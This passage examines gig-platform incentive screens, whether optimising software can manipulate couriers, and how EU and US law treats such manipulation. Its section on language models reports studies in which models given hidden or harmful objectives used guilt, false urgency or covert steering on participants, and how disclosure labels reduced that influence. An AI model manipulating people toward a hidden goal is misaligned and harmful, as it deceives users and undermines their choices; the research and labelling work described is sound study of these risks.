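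Nguyen accepts scores in ordinary games. Part of the pleasure of a board game is pursuing a perfectly clear goal for an hour and then letting go of it when the game ends. Workers find it harder to let go of a score that affects tomorrow's work, and the company designed that score for its own purposes.

At the garment factory, a manager said that workers on the trouser lines began to focus only on output "and everything else stopped mattering". He thought this was fine for them, and even fun. The jacket makers kept their own standard of good work, which is partly why the count bothered them. If the count had replaced that standard, they might have enjoyed the game more and sewn worse jackets. So a worker's enjoyment of a game can be a sign of value capture.

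A mother might start driving so that she can be at home when her daughter finishes school. After a year, she plans her weeks around keeping her status level in the rewards programme, and she often misses dinner. If a researcher asks whether the programme has been good for her, she may sincerely say yes, because she has never dropped below the top level. Her answer is weak evidence that the programme serves her goals, since she now judges it by her status level instead of by whether she is home for her daughter.

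But people's values change in every job, often for the better. An apprentice who took up tailoring for the wage may come to love a well-made sleeve, and his earlier indifference is no reason to discount what he says now. One way to tell whether a score has replaced a worker's own reasons is to ask what the new goal is for. If the driver can say that her level raises her pay by 5% and that she needs the money for rent, she still has her own reasons for pursuing it. If she would keep chasing the level after it stopped bringing her anything, the score has probably replaced them.

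Sarah Mason pushed her Lyft rating far above the point where it mattered, but she thought it was foolish to do so. Her behaviour had changed but her judgement had not, so a survey could have picked up her regret. A survey would be more likely to miss the mother, because she has no regret to report.

### Measuring what workers would endorse

An incentive passes the reflective endorsement test if a worker who understood it and knew how it had affected her hours and earnings would want it to influence her that way after thinking it over away from the app. An influence can pass the disclosure test but fail this one, as Mason's rating would by her own account.

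The test must assume that she needs to earn a living, because few people would endorse even an alarm clock if they could choose never to work again. Even with that assumption, the answer may vary from driver to driver. Someone saving for a deposit might want the app to keep prompting her until she reaches $200, while someone who has promised to be home by ten would not. A company that wants to pass the test therefore has a good reason to let workers set their own prompts.

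Regret is the easiest thing to measure. The platform could ask workers a day or a week later whether they were glad they stayed. But couriers who win a bonus are likely to be glad and those who miss it are likely to be sorry, whether or not staying was sensible. A fairer measure would include both groups and sort their answers by the odds they faced when they decided to stay.

Opt-out rates show what people do, not what they say, but many people keep whatever setting they are given. For example, when drivers complained that Uber's automatic queueing of rides kept them from stopping for the toilet, Uber added a pause button, but the queue started again with the next ride they accepted. Truth on the Market argues that drivers almost certainly prefer the queue, because they want another fare more often than a break. They probably do in the middle of a shift, but may not at the end.

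A company could learn more about what drivers want by assigning the default at random. Suppose 80% of drivers keep log-off prompts that are on by default, but only 10% turn them on when the prompts are off by default. If the two groups are similar, about 10% of drivers want the prompts enough to turn them on, 20% dislike them enough to turn them off, and the other 70% keep whichever setting the company chose. The company would mislead the public if it said that 80% of drivers want the prompts.

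Choices a worker makes in advance can show what she wants before the game influences her. The app could ask each driver at the start of a shift when she hopes to finish, then record how often its prompts keep her out later. She may have good reasons to change her mind, such as a busy evening. But if she stays late just as often when pay is poor, and still chooses the same finishing time the next day, the prompts are probably working against her plan. New workers' answers would be especially useful because value capture has had less time to affect them, though new workers know less about the job. Asking experienced drivers again after a few weeks away from the app would help correct for both value capture and inexperience.

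Whether workers endorse a practice doesn't always settle whether it is legitimate. The tired courier might later be grateful that her dispatcher lied to get her home, but he still lied to her. And a plain, honest bonus doesn't become illegitimate because a worker regrets pursuing it. The endorsement test is most useful for features that companies defend as help with self-control, such as prompts, streaks and progress bars, because it shows whether workers want that help.

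### What the courier would endorse

The courier who is six deliveries short chose her quest before it began, which is some evidence that she endorses having one, but not that she wants the app to keep her riding when her chances of finishing are poor. With a 40% chance, she would average €18 an hour over three more hours, a total of €6 less than her own minimum of €20 an hour.

If she stays only because the number six makes the bonus look close, she would probably not endorse that influence once she saw the sum. This is true even on the four evenings in ten when she wins, though she might not want to complain then.

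If she enjoys the chase enough to give up €6 for an exciting evening, she has a good reason to stay. If her chance were 60%, staying would bring €22 an hour, and the same display would encourage her to do what she already wanted. The count of deliveries therefore passes the test on some evenings and fails on others, and the platform's hidden forecast would help it tell which.

The platform could ask her on Monday morning, before her first delivery, what she would like to see on Friday night. She might choose the count alone, the count with the odds, or a suggestion to go home when the odds fall below 50%. If most couriers chose the suggestion and the platform kept showing them only the count, it could no longer claim that the count was meant to help them reach their goals.

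## Whether an optimising system can manipulate without intent

A platform may show couriers only how many more deliveries they need for a bonus, without anyone there having decided to withhold their odds of earning it. Staff can write several versions of a screen and give software an objective, such as increasing deliveries per euro of bonus. The software tries each version on some workers and keeps the one that does best. If that version leads couriers to overrate their chances, it is hard to say who manipulated them, or whether anyone did.

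### How software picks a message

Suppose a platform has three screens for couriers who are six deliveries short of a €60 quest with three hours to go. One is blank, another shows the number of deliveries left, and the last shows that number together with the platform's forecast of a 40% chance. For a few weeks the software shows each screen to a random third of these couriers and records what they do. It then calculates a score for each screen:

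S(m, x) = v × [D(m, x) − D(0, x)] − [C(m, x) − C(0, x)]

Here m is the message and x is the type of worker, in this case a courier six deliveries short. D(m, x) is the average number of deliveries such a courier makes after seeing the message, and C(m, x) is the average bonus the platform pays her. D(0, x) and C(0, x) are the same averages for the blank screen. The value v is what one more delivery is worth to the platform after subtracting the courier's base pay. From then on, the software shows each type of worker the message with the highest score.

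Engineers call the effect in the first bracket uplift, and companies use the same idea to hand out discounts. *End-to-End Cost-Effective Incentive Recommendation under Budget Constraint with Uplift Modeling* (2024) describes a method that estimates the uplift from each possible incentive and gives each customer at most one, within an overall budget. A platform could choose bonuses this way by letting m stand for the bonus instead of the message.

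Say that a delivery is worth €8, that couriers who stay make five deliveries on average, and that 40% of them earn the bonus. Each courier who stays then brings the platform

(5 × 8) − (0.4 × 60) = €16

If they all want at least €20 an hour, as the courier in the earlier example did, those who stay earn on average €6 an hour less than their minimum.

| Screen | Couriers who stay, out of 100 | Platform's gain over the blank screen | Couriers' gain over the blank screen, by their own minimum |
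|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 50 | – | – |
| Deliveries left | 70 | €320 | −€120 |
| Deliveries left and forecast | 45 | −€80 | €30 |

The screen that leaves out the odds wins, with a score of €3.20 per courier against −€0.80 for the one that includes them. Its designer may have left them out only so that a courier could read the screen at a traffic light. The software has data on deliveries and bonuses but not on what couriers thought their chances were, so it would give the same score to a message that misled them and one that merely cheered them up. The formula also leaves out the couriers' losses, shown in the last column.

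The Chinese delivery company Meituan has published a formula of this kind. *A General Framework for Budgeted Threshold Incentives on Request* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for planning bonuses, such as a reward for 40 deliveries in a week and a larger one for 55. The method groups riders by recent activity and estimates what each possible bonus would cost and how many extra deliveries it would bring. It then picks one plan per group to get the most extra deliveries within the budget. An optional term favours plans with predictable costs, but no term covers riders' hourly pay, hours or safety, even though the campaigns that matter most to the company fall on holidays and in severe weather.

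Wu and colleagues recommend targets slightly above a rider's normal number of deliveries. They describe the extra work as "freely chosen" and say that riders know exactly what they will get for it. Riders can see the target and the payment, but the company can't forecast the cost of a bonus without estimating what share of riders will earn it. When the researchers ran their method on the records of 3,000 riders, its estimates of that share were typically off by only four percentage points. A platform that used the method would therefore have something close to the forecast that the courier lacks, at least for riders like her.

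The riders in the records never saw the plans, so the records cannot show that the method gets anyone to work more. Wu and colleagues used simulations to test how riders respond. The paper is therefore better evidence of what such a system optimises for than of its actual effects.

Incentives can be a large part of pay. *Forced Volatility* (Sekharan, Kasliwal and colleagues, 2026) found that they made up about a quarter of the weekly earnings of couriers in Delhi for Blinkit, a company that delivers groceries within minutes. This estimate is based on only 23 weekly records, and the share varied considerably.

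### Who manipulated the courier

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an algorithm that tries out notifications and keeps those that get people to do what the company wants. The algorithm could easily select notifications that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. Philosophers disagree about whether to call them manipulative when no person chose them.

If manipulation requires no intent, the screen manipulated the courier from the first evening it misled her. The company would be responsible for stopping it, though its staff might deserve no blame, much as a factory has to stop a leak into a river even if nobody opened the valve. The drawback is that a display fault that hid the forecast for one night would also count as manipulation.

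If manipulation requires an intention to lead someone astray, then nobody manipulated the courier. The company might still have treated her unfairly, but that wrong would need another name. This view gives managers a reason not to find out why a message works, but it no longer excuses them once they know. Suppose an analyst reports that 25 more couriers in every hundred stay out when the forecast is missing, and a manager keeps the screen for that reason. From then on, a person has chosen the screen for its effect, even though software found it first.

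Manipulation may not require a specific intention to manipulate. Marcia Baron thinks it is enough to aim to get someone to do what you want and be reckless about how, even if you are unaware of that aim. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who sends extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, though Joan never consciously intends that. If Joan can manipulate her relatives, then perhaps an executive who intends couriers to work more can manipulate them by telling software to maximise deliveries and never asking how it does so.

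Others would say that software manipulates only in a looser sense. In the collection edited by Jongepier and Klenk, Jessica Pepp and three co-authors suggest that we might speak as if machines could manipulate us even if they literally can't. A courier could then complain about what the software did to her without proving what anyone intended. But this doesn't tell her whom to hold responsible, so she would still have to ask what people at the company knew or should have checked.

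The manipulation could also be traced to the designers' lack of care, an idea close to Klenk's indifference view. Responsibility then falls on the people who could have tested what couriers believed after seeing the screen and did not bother. This seems the best account of blame, though it needs a standard of reasonable care. It also has the awkward implication that a company that checked thoroughly and still missed the effect manipulated nobody, even though the courier rode for three hours that she would have refused had she seen the forecast. She would have a good claim to a corrected screen even if no one deserved blame for the old one.

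A careless designer is harder to identify in a large company, where one team may set the budget, another write the messages and another choose the objective. Massimiliano Cappuccio, Constantine Sandis and Austin Wyatt, also in the collection, argue that online manipulation aimed at keeping people engaged can emerge without any individual intending it, more like collective action. The courier's screen may well have come about this way. But managers decided how to divide the work, and the company collects the €16, so it would be odd if dividing the job among enough people freed the company of responsibility.

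### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Computer scientists have tried to break the problem into measurable parts. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) considers AI systems that manipulate people without their designers intending it. It describes such manipulation along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to change something about a person if the change would raise the system's score. To find such incentives, researchers draw a diagram with arrows from the system's choices to their effects. For the courier, an arrow would run from the message to her belief about her chances, then to whether she stays, how many deliveries she makes and finally the score. Because the path passes through her belief, the software has an incentive to change it. The software may not act on that incentive, however, since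 it may have too little data to discover what works.

The period over which the software adds up its score also matters. A generous offer today that brings a worker back next month might raise a score added up over a year, but not one added up over a single evening. Sarah Mason noticed that Lyft sometimes sent her a better offer after she had stayed away. Blinkit couriers told Sekharan and colleagues that new riders earned more and that pay declined with time. A long-term objective could produce both patterns, but so could a manager who had decided to spend more on recruitment. Carroll and colleagues add that engineers can introduce long-term aims without realising it, by repeatedly retraining a system and keeping the versions that make the most money.

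Carroll and colleagues use "intent" in a thin sense that does not require a mind. A system has intent if we can understand it as planning or reasoning about how its behaviour affects an objective. One proposed test is to change the effects of the system's actions and see whether its behaviour adapts. If couriers in another city stayed longer when they saw the odds, and the software switched to that screen there, its choice would depend on its effect on couriers. A faulty display would not adapt. Even fairly simple testing software might pass, however, so intent in this sense is a poor basis for blame. Carroll and colleagues also insist that such intent in a system does not relieve its designers of responsibility.

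Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to influence her. Asking her is an unreliable way to measure it, partly because people tend to agree with whatever a question suggests. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. In their view, someone who knows about an influence has been persuaded if she accepts it and coerced if she doesn't. Mason's experience as a Lyft driver fits neither category, because she understood what her rating was doing to her and thought it foolish to chase it, but nobody threatened her.

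Measuring harm means comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and the right comparison is often unclear. In the invented figures, showing only the number of deliveries left keeps 20 more couriers in every hundred working than a blank screen does, and 25 more than the screen with the forecast does. The larger figure is the right measure only if the platform owed couriers the forecast, which no experiment can settle.

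A later paper, *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), applies the framework's concepts of incentives, intent and covertness to the Act's phrase "purposefully manipulative". It treats covertness as a useful but sometimes misleading sign of manipulation. Researchers at Google DeepMind have since distinguished how often a system uses manipulative techniques from whether those techniques change people's beliefs or behaviour.

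### Language models with a goal

The software in the courier example can only pick from messages that people wrote. A language model can write a new one for each worker and reply when she objects, so there may be no designer who chose the words.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at DeepMind, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants rated their views on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some then read cards that favoured one side, while others discussed the subject with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. In one version, the researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques such as guilt and false urgency. In another, they gave it a hidden goal and told it not to deceive anyone.

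In the policy discussions, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative technique when the researchers had asked for such techniques, compared with 8.8% when the model had only the goal. A goal alone can therefore produce some manipulation that nobody requested. However, the 8.8% may include fair comments, because the count covers appeals to fear, and a frightening warning can still give someone a good reason.

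More manipulation did not reliably mean more influence. On policy, both versions of the chatbot strengthened and reversed more opinions than the cards did, and the two versions did not differ significantly. On health, the version told to manipulate reversed more opinions than the other. Conversations that appealed to guilt or fear tended to change fewer opinions. A company that counted manipulative phrases could therefore reach a very different conclusion from one that measured what its workers did.

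Language models can also be persuasive without manipulating anyone. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI instructed to provide information shifted attitudes by 8.2 percentage points more than ordinary people recruited online did. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment, begun in August 2025, in which every model tested changed views on immigration more than a short video of a human advocate did. The comparison favours the chatbots, because the video could not answer questions and a chatbot typically wrote about 600 words to each person.

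An experiment on disclosure in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) bears more directly on the courier. In it, 488 people asked a language model for advice. The model had a harmful hidden objective, such as steering someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions. After the third reply, about half of the participants saw labels naming the kind of pressure the model was using and, if they clicked, its hidden aim. People's beliefs moved towards the model's objective by 15.3 points on a 100-point scale without the labels, and by 3.3 points with them. Most of the influence seems to have depended on people not knowing about it.

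Everyone in the experiment talked to a manipulative model, so the experiment can't show whether the same labels would have put people off honest advice. The labels also relied on a plan that the model wrote before each reply. When two researchers tried to identify the techniques from the conversation alone, they agreed only moderately, and an automatic classifier hardly agreed with them.

Management consultants were already promoting AI coaching of employees in 2022. Nyman, in *The Birth of AI-driven Nudges*, quotes an article on McKinsey's website about companies that combine data on their staff to choose well-timed prompts, which they deliver "with intelligent, deliberate repetition". The article recommends the practice, so it is weak evidence of how well it works or what employees think of it. A language model could go further and argue with an employee who ignored a prompt. Nyman points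 out that advocates of such coaching have to assume that workers' interests don't conflict with the organisation's. That may be true of a clerk learning a new program, but it is false of the courier, who loses €6 on average by staying while the platform makes €16.

In the experiments, strangers had a single conversation and could then forget about it. A worker would hear from the same system every day. She might learn to ignore it, or follow its advice because she feared her employer would see if she didn't.

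### What engineers could change

Engineers could change the objective by subtracting couriers' losses from the score. In the invented example, weighting the two sides equally would not be enough, because the platform's €16 is more than the courier's €6. The screen without the odds would still score higher unless the software counted each euro a courier lost as more than €2.67 of the platform's money (16 / 6). The platform would also need to know the lowest pay each courier would accept.

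Carroll and colleagues discuss a different approach, making a system ignore its influence on certain parts of a person's state of mind. For example, the platform could choose the screen that gave couriers the most accurate idea of their chances, regardless of how many stayed. It would have to ask some couriers occasionally what they thought their chances were. This addresses the false belief directly. But if managers dropped every screen that reduced deliveries, their decisions would bring back the old incentive. The platform could also keep the screen accurate and make the bonus itself worse.

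Another remedy is to keep the objective and add a constraint on expected pay. The software could not encourage a courier to stay if she would average less than, say, €20 an hour. The platform could satisfy this rule by raising the bonus to €75:

(30 + 0.4 × 75) / 3 = €20 an hour

It would still make €10 from each courier who stayed. A constraint protects her better than a weight in the score because no amount of profit can override it, but the floor has to be high enough. With a floor of €15, her €18 would pass and the software would choose the same screen. That €18 is also an average, and on six evenings in ten she earns only €10 an hour. Software that searches through many offers will also tend to pick offers whose pay it has overestimated, so the platform would have to check what couriers actually earned.

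A pay floor does not prevent workers from being misled either. The retired engineer who stayed out until midnight because of a false 90% forecast might have earned well above the floor.

The company could bar the software from using certain information, such as a worker's debts, her income target or how she responded to earlier offers. This would make it harder to aim a message at the people least able to refuse. But it would not affect the courier's screen, which works on anyone six deliveries short. Other data can also reveal the barred information. For example, someone who always rides longest in the last week of the month may well have rent to pay. Some information also helps workers. Meituan's method uses riders' recent deliveries to set targets, and without that data it would probably give more riders targets they could not reach.

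An audit could run the disclosure test on real couriers. In the example, 70 in 100 stay when they see only the number of deliveries left, and 45 stay when they also see the forecast. A difference like that would reveal the problem without anyone deciding whether software can have intentions. The audit would miss a courier who stays either way because she can't afford to leave, and it would understate the effect if many couriers didn't read the forecast. It should also measure hours worked rather than opinions. In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, the labels changed what people thought of the model's ethics and intentions more than whether they planned to follow its advice.

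Messages written by a language model would be harder to audit, because the auditor would first have to work out what to disclose. Asking the model to record its plan before each message would help only if the record was accurate.

Outsiders have trouble doing any of this. Sekharan and colleagues built a WhatsApp chatbot so that Blinkit couriers could send in screenshots of their pay, and hoped to recruit 10 to 12 couriers at each of five stores. Many couriers stopped replying or left the job, and after eight visits the team had 23 weekly records and details of 41 orders. Even thousands of screenshots would not show what the couriers would have done if they had seen a different screen. Only the platform can vary the screen, and it has little reason to let an auditor do so if it expects an embarrassing result.

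## How the law draws the line

A platform that won't let an auditor vary its screens may still have to answer to a regulator or a court. European law now regulates in some detail the software that manages gig workers, but it has no single test for manipulation at work. Separate rules cover what companies tell workers, what worker data they use, how much pressure their software puts on workers and how much harm it does.

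The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), has the most detailed rules. It covers companies that use automated systems to organise paid work for customers, such as delivering food or translating documents online. It does not cover ordinary offices and warehouses. National governments have to write a directive into their own law, and until they do, a worker generally can't enforce it against a private company.

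### What platforms must explain

Article 9 requires a platform to tell workers which automated systems it uses and what kinds of decisions those systems make. It must also disclose the main factors in those decisions, how much each one counts, and how a worker's own data and behaviour affect the result. Workers get this information by their first working day, before any change that affects their working conditions, and whenever they ask. The rules expressly cover systems that affect earnings, and the preamble lists "providing incentives" among the management functions that algorithms increasingly perform. A company would therefore struggle to argue that its quests are exempt.

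If Domingo had been driving in a country with such a law, he could have asked whether being close to a bonus affected who got the next ride. The company would have had to tell him if it was one of the main factors. The courier who is six deliveries short would learn less, because Article 9 is about how the system makes decisions, and her 40% chance is a forecast of how her evening will go. She might be able to get the forecast under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, if the company keeps it as data about her. But the company normally has a month to reply, so the forecast could come too late for her quest, which ends in three hours.

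The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2026) warns that companies often resist requests for data by citing exceptions for trade secrets or other people's rights. Those exceptions will still apply under the directive.

Article 11 gives workers a right to an explanation of any decision that an automated system made or supported. A worker can discuss the decision with a contact person and request a review, and the platform must reply to that request in writing within two weeks. Under Article 10, only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account. The preamble extends the right to an explanation to "the lack of a decision", which ETUC takes to include cases where an app stops offering someone work without telling them. But a worker has to suspect that this has happened before she can ask about it. Wang (2026), in *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work*, describes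 freelancers who stay on online marketplaces for months while invitations from clients dwindle, and asks whether workers and regulators will see harmful decisions clearly enough to challenge them.

These rights fit the view that manipulation is hidden influence, but they reveal only part of what is hidden. A driver could know every factor behind his offers and still not notice why being $10 short of $330 makes him want to keep driving. Explanations also come after the event, so they are more useful to someone whose account the company has closed than to someone who worked two hours too long.

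### Moods, debts and consent

Article 7 bans platforms from using automated systems to process data about a worker's emotional or psychological state or her private conversations. Platforms also may not collect data about her when she is neither working nor offering to work, or predict whether she will exercise rights such as joining a union. These bans protect the self-employed as well as employees.

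Susser and colleagues believe that manipulators usually exploit a weakness in how someone thinks or feels. If they are right, Article 7 denies manipulators some of the data they would use to find one. But it does not list debts, income targets or responses to earlier offers, so a platform might still learn from a courier's record that she rarely declines a low-paid trip. Her lawyer could argue that a prediction of how she will react to a progress bar is data about her psychological state, a phrase the directive does not define. The ban could also block useful software, such as a program that infers a courier is exhausted in order to send her home, which might break the related rule against inferring workers' health.

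The directive deals with consent most directly in its preamble, where the European Union states that nobody can assume platform workers consent freely to the use of their data, because they often can't refuse without damaging their position. Platforms should therefore not rely on that consent. This resembles the test of whether a worker can afford to refuse, but it applies to everyone, including the retired engineer who could stop driving tomorrow. ETUC points out that no article repeats the statement, so a court might treat it as a principle rather than a firm rule. The statement also covers only data, and nothing else in the directive makes a courier's acceptance of a quest invalid because she needed the money.

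### Undue pressure

Article 12(3) comes closest to addressing the complaints about quests. It bars platforms from using automated systems in a way that "puts undue pressure on platform workers" or otherwise endangers their safety or health. The directive doesn't define undue pressure, but the word "otherwise" suggests that lawmakers thought of it as a danger to health. The preamble mentions software that raises the pace of work, minimises gaps between tasks and extends work beyond normal hours.

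Philosophers who describe manipulation as pressure ask how hard it would be for the person to refuse. Article 12 focuses more on how the pressure affects the worker, so a platform could break it even with a fully disclosed incentive. The Panda challenge in Budapest, which paid most to couriers who cycled for 12 to 16 hours, seems likely to break it. The article has no exception for willing workers, even if the company says that riders chose their own targets. Automatically queueing rides might also break the article if it kept tired drivers from stopping. Getting the courier to work three extra hours probably would not, unless she had been riding since the morning.

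The threat of losing work can also pressure drivers. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, Human Rights Watch, 2026) reports that drivers in a dozen countries accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk. An employed driver in that position would have a strong case under Article 12.

A self-employed driver would have no protection from undue pressure under the directive, because it defines a "platform worker" as someone with an employment relationship. A company that breaks the data rules in Articles 7 to 11 risks fines of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, as under the GDPR, while each government sets its own penalties for undue pressure.

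### Who counts as an employee

MindLounge's *Is the algorithm your boss?* (2026) cites estimates from the Council of the EU that 93% of people who work through platforms are formally self-employed, and that about 5 million of the 28.3 million in 2022 may be self-employed only on paper. If courts reclassified all 5 million, the share with employee status would be roughly

7% + (5 / 28.3) ≈ 25%

On these figures, which come from surveys, three quarters of them would still have no protection from undue pressure under the directive.

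The directive makes reclassification easier. If facts indicate that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes that she is an employee unless the company proves otherwise. Courts must look mainly at how the work is actually done, including the use of algorithms, whatever the contract calls it. A status level that ties a courier's choice of hours to her acceptance rate could therefore count as evidence of control. If it did, platforms would lose much of the legal advantage of offering incentives instead of giving orders.

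Employees usually have a right to the minimum wage as well. That right would give couriers something like the guaranteed base pay Burawoy's machine operators had, and make it easier to turn down a poor quest.

Governments can decide in detail what counts as direction and control, so employers and unions are now arguing about it. One dispute concerns four signs of independence, including the freedom to turn down tasks, that the EU's Court of Justice listed in a 2020 case about a courier for the delivery company Yodel. ETUC reports that Polish employers want any one of the four to be enough to stop a worker from using the presumption, whereas the court applied them together and required the independence to be real. Under the employers' proposal, a courier's right to decline an order would count against her even if she lost the choice of her hours by declining.

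A platform must also inform and consult employees' representatives before introducing an automated system or substantially changing its use. The representatives can bring in an expert, at the platform's expense if it has more than 250 workers in the country. It is unclear whether a new quest within an existing system would count as a substantial change.

Consultation does not give workers a veto. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, argue that workers have little influence if they hear about a system only shortly before the company installs it, and that unions should be able to bargain over its design. They cite an OECD experiment in three German firms in which consultation improved job quality while preserving the productivity gains. Three firms are a small sample, but the result is some evidence that consultation does not make software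 useless.

### After the deadline

Governments had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. All but four missed the deadline, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, a report for EUobserver (Stawiska, 2026). Hungarian journalist Haász (2026), drawing on the same report, names the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. Lithuania's inclusion is less certain because Simet and Bacciarelli counted only the other three on 1 December.

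About ten other governments had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the directive. France's labour minister had said the country would be late. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft.

On the day of the deadline, Roxana Mînzatu, the European Commission's executive vice-president for social rights, urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The Commission can take late governments to the Court of Justice, which can fine them. In 2025 the court fined Germany €34 million for its delay in adopting a whistle-blower directive.

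Unions warn that some governments plan to weaken their existing labour laws. Simits (2026) reports in *Delivery workers demand stronger protections as Greece prepares to adopt EU platform* that fourteen Greek delivery workers' unions asked in October for stronger protections in the national law. Platforms emphasise workers' independence. In an earlier statement quoted by the Luxembourg news outlet Delano, Uber called for national laws that protect workers "while maintaining the independence they prefer". By Just Eat Takeaway's own figure, eight in ten of its couriers in the UK and Ireland chose the job mainly for its flexibility, which is consistent with independent research on couriers. The figure does not show that they would object to learning how the app sets their bonuses.

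Workers in the countries that are late still have rights under older laws. The GDPR already restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. In August 2026 Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for firing drivers through automated systems. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled against Deliveroo because its system gave riders less access to shifts if they had missed work, even when they were ill or on strike.

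### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act applies directly in every member state and covers ordinary workplaces as well as platforms. Since 2 February 2025 it has banned AI systems that distort people's behaviour by manipulating them or exploiting certain vulnerabilities, if this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to cause it. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The Act's separate duties for high-risk systems, which include those that allocate tasks and evaluate workers, were due to apply from August 2026. According to MindLounge, amendments published in July moved that date to 2 December 2027. The delay does not affect the bans.

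Software that uses data to learn which screen keeps couriers working is probably an AI system, but a quest with a fixed bonus and a fixed target is not.

The next element is the technique, which must be subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive". A false 90% forecast, like the one that kept the retired engineer out until midnight, is plainly deceptive. The courier's screen is harder to classify because everything on it is true. In non-binding guidelines published in February 2025, the Commission accepts that a system can use manipulative techniques that nobody at the company intended, for example because it learned them from its training data. The Commission is more lenient towards a company that took proper steps to prevent this, which brings it close to the view that a designer's lack of care can amount to manipulation. Software that chose the screen that left out the odds might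 qualify as manipulative, especially if nobody had checked what couriers believed after seeing it.

The technique must also appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. Having either this aim or this effect is enough. In the invented example, leaving out the forecast keeps 25 more couriers in every hundred working, which would be good evidence of an effect. The company could reply that a blank screen shows no odds either, and that telling a courier a true number cannot impair her judgement. European consumer law counters this argument by treating the omission of important information as misleading, but a courier at work is not a consumer.

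The Tampa message is more likely to meet this element than the first, because an arbitrary round number could well lead a driver to take a trip he would otherwise have refused. But if staff programmed the app to show the next multiple of ten, the message would not come from an AI system.

Most quests and messages probably wouldn't cause enough harm for the Act to prohibit them. The courier loses €6 on average by staying. The Act's preamble recognises harm that builds up over time, and fifty such evenings would cost her €300, which a court might or might not consider significant. A crash at the end of a fourteen-hour day would be a much clearer case, if the company could have foreseen it. The engineer lost an evening, so the lie that kept him out may well be legal under the Act, although most philosophers would call it a textbook case of manipulation. He might still have a claim under ordinary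 contract law.

The ban on exploiting vulnerability covers weaknesses due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation", and it applies even if no one is tricked. It is therefore closer to Susser's idea of exploitation. One of the Commission's examples is AI that targets people in severe financial difficulty with advertisements for predatory financial products. Some couriers are that poor. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a survey of about 1,000 delivery workers in Paris and Bordeaux, in which over half had been too short of money to eat properly on at least one day in the previous year.

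Suppose a platform's software learned to offer its worst quests to couriers in that position, because those couriers accepted them. The couriers would clearly be vulnerable, and weeks of badly paid night work could be significant harm. The company would probably dispute that it had distorted their behaviour, since a hungry person who accepts a poor offer may be responding sensibly to her situation. The fair-offer view includes the same point. The ban would be easier to apply if the software also timed its offers for the days when couriers were most desperate.

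Workers outside platforms have fewer specific protections. A warehouse game run by simple software falls outside both the directive and the AI Act. Aloisi and De Stefano add that a system can comply with data protection law and still set unreasonable targets. They want the planned Quality Jobs Act to cover algorithmic management in every sector. At the end of November, Mînzatu hoped the Commission would adopt it in early December, but EU governments and the European Parliament would still have to approve it.

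### A new treaty and American law

At its 2026 conference, the International Labour Organization, the UN agency that sets labour standards, adopted its first convention on platform work. The convention binds only countries that ratify it. Simet and Bacciarelli are urging governments to ratify it and think the convention would set a minimum standard worldwide.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive gig workers. In 2024 it accused Lyft of advertising guarantees, such as $975 for 45 rides in a weekend, without making clear that this was a minimum for the driver's total earnings and not a bonus. Lyft agreed to pay $2.1 million. The guarantees resembled a misleading quest, though the case concerned the terms of the payment and not the driver's chance of earning it. The Commission can also treat omitting important information as deception, so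 a platform that hid poor odds would run some legal risk.

State laws deal with parts of the problem. A 2024 Colorado law requires ride-hail companies to tell drivers what the passenger paid for each trip. Since November 2025, New York has required businesses to tell consumers when an algorithm uses their personal data to set a price, but the rule does not cover workers' pay. In October 2025, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required notice of automated systems at work and human review of some decisions to discipline or dismiss workers.

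A bill introduced in Congress in July 2025, still a proposal, would go further and ban companies from setting individuals' pay based on surveillance of them. It would address Dubal's complaint about unequal pay, but it might also stop a platform from using a courier's recent deliveries to set a target she can reach. It would do little about the message in Tampa, which offered the driver no change in pay.
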